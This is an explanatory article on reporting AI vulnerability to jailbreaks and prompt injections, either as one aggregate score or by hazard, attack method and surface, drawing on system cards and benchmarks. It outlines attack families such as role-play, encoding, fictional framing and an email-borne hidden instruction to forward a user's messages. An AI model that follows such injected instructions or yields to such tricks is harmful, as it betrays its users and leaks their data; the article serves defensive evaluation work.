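# Reporting AI model vulnerability by attack category or as a single score

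## What is a vulnerability score, and what counts as a category?

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually has people or other AI programs attack it. The attackers try to get the model to help with something it should refuse, such as fraud or weapons, or to act against the person using it. A vulnerability score is a number that records how well they did. Developers and outside testers can publish one score for the whole model, called an aggregate score, or a separate score for each category of weakness. The two forms can give very different impressions of the same test, and people in the field disagree about how much detail the public should see.

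### System cards

Most developers publish their figures in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests and risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many people still call it a "model card," the older term. Strictly, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers what the company has built around it, but developers rarely keep to this distinction.

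A score for "Claude" means little until the reader knows which safeguards were on. Safeguards are everything meant to block misuse, which includes the model's own training and the filters and monitors around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which gives only a small part of its more than 200 pages to attack results, covers one model under two names. Fable is available to anyone and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

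### How a red-team test runs

Testers call this kind of exercise red teaming. A red-team test that produces a score has four parts: a harmful request, an attack, a response and a judge.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), produced for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. Each model received 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and then versions of the same requests that had been reworded or repackaged as attacks. The plain requests provide a baseline, because some models answer harmful requests without any attack, which is a different problem from refusals that fail under attack. Across the eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The benchmark calls this difference of 7.57 percentage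 points the resilience gap.

A judge then decides which responses were unsafe. The judge can be a person, another language model, or a simple program that looks for the wording of a refusal. Studies define a successful attack differently. Maple and colleagues found that success can mean that the model did not explicitly refuse, that it made a real attempt at an answer, or that it provided what was requested. Their own judge, a group of language models, gives each response two ratings from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for supplying usable help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either rating counts as a success for the attacker, so a response that condemns the act but then explains how to do it counts against the model.

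### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model by writing a prompt meant to get past its safeguards and obtain something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in content the model will read during a task, hoping the model will follow them.

Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. A user asks an AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as write) to summarise their inbox. The agent reads the hidden instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to pick a target, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

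The weakness arises because developers of these applications join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, and current language models enforce no security boundary between the two. David C explains this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI from the US standards agency NIST, put it under "direct" prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification. Separating the two is useful for anyone reading scores, because a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. A model resists a jailbreak by refusing the user, but it resists an injection by continuing the user's task and ignoring instructions from someone else.

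### Attack success rate

The usual score for either kind of attack is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (attacked responses that the judge counts as successes) ÷ (attacked responses evaluated)

A lower vulnerability score is better for the developer. Some companies instead report a robustness score, where higher is better. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 does this, according to VentureBeat.

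The formula is simple, but the same model can get very different scores depending on the test set-up. In an invented test of 100 harmful requests, with one try at each and the filters off, a model that complies with 10 scores 10%. A filter that catches eight of those ten lowers the score to 2%. With the filter off and ten tries at each request, each with an independent 10% chance of working, about 65 of the 100 requests will succeed at least once, so the score is about 65%. With one try and no filter, a judge that misclassifies one in ten successes and one in ten refusals will miss one of the ten real successes and wrongly flag nine of the 90 refusals, so the score is 18%.

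The jump to 65% comes from the attempt budget, which is the number of tries (or the amount of money) the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison in which Huang and colleagues rated their own attack method at 89% and a rival at 31%. Their method got 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival got one response.

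A judge's errors can also distort a comparison in a less visible way. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. But the judge misses more of the real successes against the first system and raises more false alarms about the second, so the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first system is safer.

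The spread is just as wide in practice. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic used an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at a prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. The company published the results for Fable 5.1 both ways, with and without an extra filter that checks incoming content for injected instructions:

| Fable 5.1, coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Without the extra filter | With the extra filter |
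|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Any of the four figures, which range from about 2% to nearly 78%, could serve as the headline. If every scenario had carried the same 9.26% chance per attempt, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all forty. The attacks never succeeded in nine, so the successes must have been concentrated in some of the scenarios, and the average of 9.26% describes few scenarios well.

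The score also comes mostly from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because another filter, for cybersecurity content, was running throughout and passed 95% of the answered requests to it. Among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, no attack succeeded. The score still fairly represents what customers would encounter, since the product diverts requests in the same way, but it gives little information about Fable 5.1 itself. It also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. A version of the same attack program that was trained for longer succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without the extra filter.

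### Three things that "category" can mean

A developer who promises results "by category" could mean any of three breakdowns. A hazard category is a class of harmful outcome, such as fraud or chemical weapons. An attack method category is a class of technique for getting past safeguards, such as role-play or encoding. A surface is the setting of the attack, such as a chat window, a browser, a coding tool or a computer desktop.

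One test from Anthropic's card shows how a single case gets a label of each sort. A tester asked the model to write a scene for a novel in which somebody makes a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The hazard is election interference, the method is fictional framing, and the surface is chat. The model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, on the grounds that the script would work just as well outside the novel. (Here the judge has some work to do, since the model neither refused nor complied.)

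Each label can change independently of the others. The tester could keep the phone call request and the chat window but drop the fictional framing and repeatedly reword the request instead. The tester could also use the fictional framing to ask for a fraudulent invoice, or hide the original request in a web page for a browser agent to read, which would turn the jailbreak into a prompt injection.

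Maple and colleagues treat hazards and methods as independent dimensions, since one method can serve any hazard and testers can approach one hazard by many methods. Surface is a third dimension, so a full report is a table with a cell for every combination of the three. Their benchmark has eleven hazards and eight method categories (other schemes divide methods differently), and Anthropic tests prompt injection on four surfaces. Combining these lists would give 352 cells for one model, and varying the attempt budget or the filters would add more. Some of the combinations would make little sense, and many cells would have too few test cases to support a reliable rate.

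An aggregate score is one average over the whole table:

aggregate score = Σ (share of test cases in the cell × attack success rate in the cell)

Readers tend not to see the shares. Whoever designs the test chooses them, and they may not reflect how often real attackers try each thing or how much damage would follow. In the MLCommons benchmark, every hazard got 24 requests, so the overall rate of 18.65% is a simple average of the eleven hazard rates, and a copyright violation counts as much as help with a weapon of mass destruction.

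The choice of categories also matters. Grouped by hazard, the MLCommons rates under attack fall in a fairly narrow range, from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property. Grouped by attack method, rates for the same responses range from 12.0% to 35.7%, with role-play and templates highest. Someone who saw only the hazard figures would think the models were about equally weak everywhere. Even both sets of totals together would not show the rate for each combination of method and hazard, because a method that works well on average may work badly for a particular hazard.

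The difference between surfaces can be even larger. On computer-desktop tasks, 0.07% of injections succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.26% on coding tasks. Both tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario and used no extra filter.

Uneven protection of this sort partly explains why public evidence about AI safeguards seems so contradictory. Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, scores a model by how long its staff need to break it. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that one model took them about five hours for requests connected with biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A company can therefore publish a card in which its model looks robust on the same day that users post embarrassing failures, and both can be accurate.

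### The dispute over detail

The people who have to act on these figures mostly want them broken down rather than combined into a single score. VentureBeat argued in early 2026 that rates for each attack surface give corporate security chiefs something to base purchases on. A firm that uses a model only for coding learns little from a number that mixes in browser attacks. Researchers want to compare systems, and *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes machine-readable cards for this purpose that list each version's security flaws, hazards and fixes. Regulators need to know what a test left out. Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to the organisations that respond to such exploitation.

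One objection to publishing detailed results is that a list of weak spots also helps attackers. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of conflict the transparency-security trade-off. For weapons of mass destruction, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all tested models. They also withheld individual models' hazard figures in every other category, but because their judge still made too many mistakes for them to give honest margins of error. Another objection is that developers are punished for publishing detail. When Anthropic published browser results for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, VentureBeat's headline was that attackers had hijacked the agent 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. With safeguards on, the figure was 0.5%. OpenAI's card from the month before had covered prompt injection on only one surface, using attacks the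 company already knew. A developer can also publish bad numbers and still be accused of a lack of candour. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for disclosing the models' safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

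## Which category schemes are in use?

The field has not agreed on a standard set of categories for reporting results. There are separate schemes for classifying harms, attack methods and attack surfaces, and their designers had different uses in mind.

### Harms

MLCommons sorts harms into twelve hazard categories for AILuminate, its general safety benchmark: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, sexual content and specialised advice. The benchmark tests how models answer requests when nobody is trying to get round their safeguards.

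The consortium's jailbreak benchmark drops the specialised advice category. AILuminate's rules allow a full answer to a medical, legal, financial or electoral question as long as the model adds that it is not a professional and may be wrong, so a jailbreak could only remove the disclaimer. Maple and colleagues reasoned that someone who attacks a model will ignore its disclaimers anyway.

The marking rules also differ by hazard. For hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content, the text itself is the harm, so a response can count as usable help without containing any instructions. For child sexual exploitation, the judge makes no allowance for fiction and does not assume a benign motive. Two hazards can therefore have the same attack success rate even though one was marked more strictly.

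Academic benchmarks use different categories. HarmBench, from 2024, has seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, copyright and misinformation. SORRY-Bench, from the same year, is much more fine-grained, with 44 topics. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 16 categories to compare 17 attack methods.

The newest scheme, the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, is meant for companies that buy AI. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, developed it with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organisations, and introduced it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Its five risk areas are cybersecurity (for example, offensive hacking), data protection (disclosure of personal data), content (self-harm), human-AI interaction (sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear) and bias (marginalisation). The firm warns that its examples for each area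 are not a full list.

Most of this taxonomy does not have tests yet. The Safety Index launched alongside it covers four of the example risks: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left bias and manipulation for later because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context.

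### Attack methods

Three public catalogues from security and standards bodies each sort attacks on AI differently. NIST's 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025) groups attacks on generative AI largely by what the attacker wants, such as disrupting a service, extracting private data or enabling misuse. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, ranks the top ten risks for applications that use language models. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base from an American research non-profit, arranges techniques by the stage of an intrusion at which an attacker would use them. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found in *SoK* that the three share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection.

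In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) grant that categories like these suit a company's risk register or an audit report, but object that nobody can build a jailbreak test from them. A label such as "policy evasion" covers both a request in code and a request inside a role-play, so a success rate for policy evasion doesn't show a developer which defence failed.

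Their alternative, written for MLCommons, sorts attacks only by how the prompt works on the model. The idea of keeping method apart from harm was not new. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, in 2023, had already treated them as independent, and that paper took its labels for methods from linguistics, with separate classes for tricks of spelling, vocabulary, syntax, meaning and use. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families and eight categories:

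| Family | What the attacker does | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning | Edits by hand to one prompt; edits that work on many prompts |
| Encoding abuse | Changes the form in which the request reaches the model | Encodings and unusual characters; wrappers and structured formats |
| Overt carriers | Openly pushes the model to behave differently | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
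| Composition and ordering | Arranges the parts of a prompt so that the whole looks acceptable | Innocent-looking context; assembly from fragments |

The categories divide again into seventeen "leaves", the smallest units. Edits by hand, for example, split into changes to individual characters and changes to whole phrases.

The MLCommons group built the tree by collecting attacks from papers and practitioners' lists, drafting a structure, and then trying to place every attack in it. When an attack fitted two leaves or none, they tightened the definitions, and if that failed, they split or merged branches. They also assessed their taxonomy and eight earlier schemes against six requirements. The MLCommons taxonomy met all six and no earlier scheme met more than three, but this result is less impressive because the group wrote the requirements itself.

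### How the one-leaf rule works

One of those requirements is that every attack belongs to exactly one leaf. The earlier example of a tester who wanted a scene for a novel that included a deceptive phone call about polling places can illustrate the procedure.

1. The labeller checks that the attack is in scope. It has to be a single text prompt that the user sends to the model. The request for a scene passes, but a long conversation or an instruction on a web page would not.
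2. The labeller disregards the harm. It makes no difference that the subject is election interference.
3. The labeller looks for the mechanism that does most of the work of getting the request past the safeguards. Here the spelling is normal, nothing is in code and nobody orders the model to drop its rules, so the work falls to the story around the request.
4. At each fork in the tree, the labeller applies the one criterion that separates the branches. A prompt that gives the model a character to play goes under role-play and templates. A prompt that surrounds the request with innocent-looking context goes under composition. The tester gave the model no character, so the scene probably belongs under composition.
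5. The labeller follows the branch down to a leaf and checks the choice against that leaf's definition and its example.

The categories don't overlap, so each attack has one label and each success counts once. A benchmark can add new leaf categories in a later release without relabeling old attacks. With looser labels, a model could appear to improve only because the testers had classified the attacks differently.

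The novel example also shows that some families are hard to tell apart. If the tester had asked the model to speak as the caller, the same request might have belonged to a different family. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by putting role-play, innocent context and fiction together in one of its seven families.

### Attacks that combine mechanisms

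The rule is harder to apply when an attack uses several mechanisms at once, which seems to be the usual case. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, notes in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that jailbreaks usually combine several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis reached the same conclusion about prompt injections after merging twenty public datasets into a set of 444,498 attack instructions and labelling thousands of them.

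The MLCommons taxonomy classifies a combined attack by its dominant mechanism. The current version excludes attacks with no clearly dominant mechanism, which Maple and colleagues reserve for a future version. Other schemes classify combined attacks differently, and a hypothetical test shows how much this choice can affect the results. Suppose 40 attacks use only role-play, 40 use only encoding, and 20 use both. Attacks with one mechanism succeed 10% of the time, and attacks with both succeed 60%.

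| What the tester does with the 20 combined attacks | Role-play | Encoding | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files them under role-play, as dominant | 26.7% | 10% | – |
| Files them under encoding, as dominant | 10% | 26.7% | – |
| Leaves them out | 10% | 10% | – |
| Gives them both labels | 26.7% | 26.7% | – |
| Puts them in a category of their own | 10% | 10% | 60% |

The model's responses are the same in every row. A developer who saw only the first row would work on role-play, and one who saw only the second would work on encoding. The third row leaves out the model's worst weakness, and only the last row shows that the combination is the problem.

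*JailBound* (2026) takes the approach in the last row, with a class for hybrid attacks, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar group for mixed ones. Such a class can become a catch-all, since two mixed attacks may have nothing in common. Giarrusso and colleagues instead marked every technique they found in 1,364 conversations, most of them in Italian, with an average of about three attack prompts each. This preserves the information about which techniques were used, but one successful attack then counts in several categories.

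Some of the trouble comes from using one label for two different properties of an attack. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also classifies attacks by dominant mechanism, but some of its seven types describe how the prompt works and others describe how the attacker produced it. An attack that persuades the model with text written by another language model could reasonably be placed in two of the types. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) instead gives each attack two labels, one for how the attacker searches for a working prompt and one for how the prompt disguises the request.

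An attack's technique is harder to label consistently than its target, even with clear rules. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers into a grid by target and technique, using a language model for most of the labelling. When they had a different model label 200 of the attacks, its labels matched the original target for 94.5% of them but the original grid cell for only 80.5%. Most of the disagreements were about technique.

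### Surfaces

Surface labels mostly follow a company's products, as Anthropic's four do. This division is useful because attacks do different damage in different products. Damianakis and Psounis list working exploits that took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, ran code through GitHub Copilot and took over an account through an AI browser.

A product name also combines several factors that could each affect the result. Damianakis and Psounis call these factors "delivery". They include whether the text comes from the user or from outside content, the channel (an email, a web page, a file), the medium (text, image or audio), any trick that hides the text from human readers, and the number of turns in the conversation. Their taxonomy deliberately leaves delivery out so that the same injection gets the same label wherever it appears.

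Two developers could publish scores for a "browser" category without having run comparable tests. One might put injections only in the visible text of web pages, while the other also hides them in images and in emails that the agent opens through a webmail site. The second test is more thorough and would probably produce a worse score.

### Why results do not transfer between schemes

Maple and colleagues point out that SORRY-Bench and other broad benchmarks each define harms in their own way, so a result for one hazard cannot carry over from one benchmark to another. The MLCommons hazards and the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy make a good test of this, since both are recent and both sort harms. Matching them by name gives roughly this:

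| MLCommons hazard | Nearest example in the enterprise taxonomy | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm (content) | Close |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (content) | Close |
| Child sexual exploitation | Child safety (content) | The enterprise label is broader |
| Sexual content | Non-consensual sexual imagery (content) | Partial overlap |
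| Privacy | Disclosure of personal data (data protection) | Partial overlap |
| Non-violent crimes | Offensive hacking (cybersecurity) | Hacking is one crime among many |
| Violent crimes, defamation, intellectual property | None | – |
| None | Malicious tool calls, model theft, sycophancy | – |

The two schemes also differ in how fine their categories are. Suppose a developer publishes a failure rate of 5% for "content", from a test with equal numbers of cases on self-harm, child safety and weapons. The model might have failed 5% of the cases on each topic, or 15% on one and none on the others, so a reader could not work out separate rates for the MLCommons hazards. A reader converting MLCommons figures into a "content" rate could average the three nearest hazards, but would have to guess how many cases of each the enterprise test contained, and would have no figure for non-consensual imagery.

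Tests may measure different things even when their category names match. For harmful requests, the Safety Index records whether the model refused, while the MLCommons judge rates whether the reply treats the act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help. If someone asks about self-harm, a sympathetic reply that neither refuses nor helps with the act could fail on the Safety Index but pass at MLCommons.

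Inconsistent names for attack methods make category schemes hard to compare, even before considering where each scheme draws its boundaries. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known attack under 29 different names in 376 papers. A reader going by the names could easily think two studies had tested different attacks when they had tested the same one.

### How boundaries hide or exaggerate a weakness

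A broad category hides a weakness by averaging it with attacks the model resists. In Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 60 of the 507 leaves are catch-alls that each hold ten or more distinct attacks, and the largest, for subtle alterations to images, holds 126. If a model resisted 120 of those completely and failed against the other six every time, a test that tried each attack equally often would give an attack success rate of just under 5% for the category, although an attacker who knew about the six could succeed every time.

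A few easy cases can distort a small category's score in the other direction. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, has 5,796 cases of gradual escalation and 34 of obfuscation and encoding. If ten of the 34 were requests that almost every model answers, the category would score at least 29%, and obfuscation would look like a serious weakness. The same ten cases would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the escalation score.

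Testers can reduce this problem by screening the requests. For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues ran a public set of about 12,000 requests on twelve models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, which showed that the requests could draw out harmful answers. For each hazard, they then shortlisted the 75 that the most models had handled safely, which removed the easy cases. Two reviewers chose 24 of the 75, favouring short, clear requests that would survive rewording. This makes the hazards more comparable, but the rate for "privacy" then covers only 24 hand-picked requests, and other privacy requests might give a very different rate.

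Splitting a catch-all category into narrower ones reveals its weak spots, but it also creates more categories so small that a few unusual cases decide their scores.

### What the schemes leave out

The MLCommons attack taxonomy covers only exchanges in which a user sends a single English text prompt and the model answers it. It leaves out conversations over several turns, other languages, injections through documents or tools, and tampering with the model's training. Maple and colleagues list these exclusions and explain that a single prompt is much easier to label and to retest in the same way. MLCommons plans to extend the work to prompts that combine text and images.

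Tests that leave out conversations miss some failures. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for the technology company Cisco, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks over several turns. The two kinds of test ranked the models differently and found different failures. A buyer who relied on the single-prompt results could choose a model that does worse in long conversations, which many people have with chatbots.

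Benchmarks that specialise in different attacks can still leave gaps when combined. Iyer and colleagues checked HarmBench and two benchmarks for AI agents, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, against the 24 cells of their grid. HarmBench covers four cells, some only partly, and all four concern getting a model to produce harmful text. Both agent benchmarks cover the same two cells, in which outside content hijacks the agent or extracts information. None of the three tests the other 18 cells, although a few of those are combinations that nobody has yet described in a paper.

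Damianakis and Psounis found that participants in a public competition, who could adapt their injections as they went, favoured the mechanisms that curated benchmarks sample least. All six benchmarks that Iyer's team examined omit an entire row of his grid, attacks that slow a service down or run up its costs. Published attacks of this kind have made models use 46 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for).

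## What does a single score hide, and what is it good for?

Suppose testers attack two models 100 times in each of four categories. Model A fails 5% of the cases in every category. Model B fails none in the first three and 20% in the fourth. Both have an aggregate score of 5%, and an attacker who picked categories at random would succeed equally often against either. An attacker who knew B's weak category, or found it by trial and error, would succeed four times as often against B as against A.

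How freely attackers can choose among categories depends on what the categories are. If they are attack methods, attackers can choose almost freely, since someone who wants a fraudulent invoice doesn't care which trick produces it. If they are hazards, an attacker who wants a chemical weapon gains nothing from a model's weakness on copyright. If they are surfaces, the attacker can only use the products that the victim uses. An average over methods is therefore the most misleading of the three, while a high rate for one hazard matters mainly to the people who have to deal with it.

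Real models can be much more uneven than B. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tested 13 models as agents with access to outside tools, using 20 types of attack. The models' average attack success rates ran from 33.05% to 55.12%, but each model had at least one type of attack that never worked on it and at least one that always did. Identity injection had a 100% success rate across the models, so a lower average gave a model no protection against it.

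### Unequal mixes of test cases

An average can also rank two models the wrong way round. Here are two more invented models, C and D, whose testers spread 1,000 attacks differently over two categories:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| First category | 2 of 100 (2%) | 27 of 900 (3%) |
| Second category | 180 of 900 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Total | 182 of 1,000 (18.2%) | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) |

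C is less vulnerable than D in both categories, yet its overall score is three and a half times as high. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens because C faced mostly the harder category and D mostly the easier one. If both models had faced equal numbers of attacks from each category, C would have scored 11% and D 14%.

Two developers who each design their own test will almost never use the same mix of attacks, which is one reason Chouldechova and colleagues regard many comparisons of attack success rates as apples to oranges. Even within a single study, the average depends on which results are included. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) ran eight attacks on three models, and one of its scoring procedures gave an average success rate of 68.3%. Adding the results for the same requests without any attack lowered the average to 62.1%.

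### Alternatives to the average

The simplest alternative is to report the worst category:

worst-category score = the highest attack success rate in any category

This gives 5% for A and 20% for B. Like any category score, it depends on how the testers draw the category boundaries. Splitting a category can raise the worst score but never lower it, and merging categories can do the reverse. If B's developer merged the third and fourth categories, B's worst score would fall from 20% to 10%.

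The same problem exists inside a single attack method. Most methods have settings that the attacker can vary, and a paper about a method usually gives the success rate for only a few of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two further measures, where "best" means best for the attacker:

variant sensitivity measure = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

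union coverage = (requests that at least one variant broke) ÷ (all requests tested)

The first measure runs from 0, when every variant works equally well, to nearly 1, when only one variant works well. It also works for categories, where A would get 0 and B would get (20 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.75.

Their most striking example was an encoding attack with 36 variants, tried on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best variant succeeded 81% of the time and the average variant 15.94%. The variant sensitivity is (81 − 15.94) ÷ 81, or about 0.80. Union coverage was 100%, because at least one variant succeeded for each request. Someone who read only "81%" would overestimate how well the attack usually works and wrongly suppose that 19 of the requests were safe from it. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a more resistant model, the best variant succeeded only 17% of the time, but the 36 variants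 together succeeded on 43 of the 100 requests.

Maple and colleagues argue that the best variant's success rate doesn't account for attackers switching to another variant when the best one fails on a particular request. This is their reply to the objection that the best variant's rate is the one that counts, because real attackers will use that variant. They agree that papers should publish that rate.

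Both measures depend on the test design, though. Fifteen of the 36 variants never succeeded against Mistral-7B. Without them, the mean would be 27.3% and the variant sensitivity 0.66 for the same model. Union coverage also gives the attacker 36 tries at each request, whereas the best rate comes from one variant, so some of the difference may reflect more attempts.

In another of their experiments, three styles of persuasion, each used for one round, succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one style worked on 48%. Three independent tries at those rates would have succeeded on about 49%. The study did not run the best style three times, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from using different styles rather than from trying more times.

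Union coverage can't be calculated from the separate rates. With rates of 19%, 17% and 24%, the three styles together could have broken anywhere from 24% of the requests, if the two weaker styles broke only requests that the strongest also broke, to 60%, if no two styles broke the same request.

### Single prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang's study for Cisco shows how much an average can hide about commercial models. They tested each model with the same 2,006 single prompts and an average of about 466 conversational attacks, in which the attacker could adapt after each reply. The models were tested without the extra filters that a finished product might have.

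| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

GPT-5.4 looks far safer than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on single prompts and far less safe in conversations. If the two scores are averaged, GPT-5.4 comes out ahead when conversations get less than about 65% of the weight, and Nova 2 Lite comes out ahead when they get more. The right weight depends on what the buyer wants the model for, so no test can supply it. A company that sends the model one document at a time should care mostly about the single-prompt score, and one that runs a public chatbot should care more about the conversation score.

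The two Grok rows are for the same model with one setting changed, so even a single score for "Grok 4.1 Fast" would average two quite different products.

Conley and Chang also want developers to publish a success rate for each of five conversational strategies, such as role-play or gradual escalation. They note that within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were between 79.51 and 89.25 percentage points apart. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the overall conversation scores also span 80.41 points. The gaps within strategies may largely repeat that difference. Across all models, the strategies differed much less, with success rates from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. A table by strategy would still be useful if different models were most vulnerable to different strategies, and Conley and Chang report some variation of this kind, even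 among the more resistant models. But their case for separating conversations from single prompts is much stronger.

Cisco, the vendor behind the study, argues in its summary that no model is safe enough without outside protection, and mentions its product for this, AI Defense. The researchers also chose some of the prompts because they were known to be effective, so the rates reflect a deliberately hard test rather than ordinary use. Neither Cisco's commercial interest nor the choice of prompts explains the reversal between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite, because both models received the same single prompts and faced the same kind of conversational attack.

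### Three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests in ten hazard categories and 55 subcategories. All three models faced two kinds of automated attack. In adaptive search, an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompts in response to the target's replies. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, without feedback, to make it sound acceptable. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

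| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Cybersecurity, both attacks | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety, both attacks | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Crime and economic harm, both attacks | 8.21% | 1.72% | 13.52% |

Adaptive search was the strongest attack against all three models by the study's counts, although Franco writes that the strongest attack is not the same for every model. The models differ in how much weaker persuasion is than search. Persuasion hardly ever worked against Fable 5, but it did almost as well as the far more laborious search against Fable 5.1.

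The models' weak spots differ too. Among the 55 subcategories, Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation (45.6%). Fable 5 had the best overall score and the lowest failure rate in nine of the ten categories, but it failed 21.7% of misinformation attacks, more than either of the other models. A social network that cared mainly about misinformation but chose by overall score would have picked the model that was weakest in that category.

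The overall score also hides why Fable 5 did so well. It returned text in reply to only 56.1% of the attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attacks that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8, so Fable 5's lead there almost disappears. Its lead against persuasion remains (0.7% versus 3.1%). For someone who cares only about misuse, a blank reply is as good as a refusal, and the unadjusted figures are the right ones. A customer might also want to know whether the model goes silent on legitimate questions, which no attack success rate measures.

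Fable 5.1's poor showing calls for some caution because Franco tested it months after the other two, with a newer attacking model, and did not rerun Fable 5 against that attacker. Franco considers the direction of the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 defensible but its size uncertain. The order of the bottom two also depends on how the judges' votes are counted. If one judge's vote were enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 would score 10.39% and Fable 5.1 9.91%. Fable 5 comes first under every voting rule.

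### The case for one number

A full breakdown of Franco's results by subcategory and attack would contain 330 rates for three models. Most people who choose a model have neither the time nor the training to weigh that many rates. They will average them anyway, probably roughly and in their heads, and give too much weight to whichever figure they saw last. An evaluator who publishes one score has at least chosen the weights with some thought and applied the same ones to every model. That helps a purchasing department with a shortlist of ten, or a journalist or legislator who needs to know roughly which products are worst.

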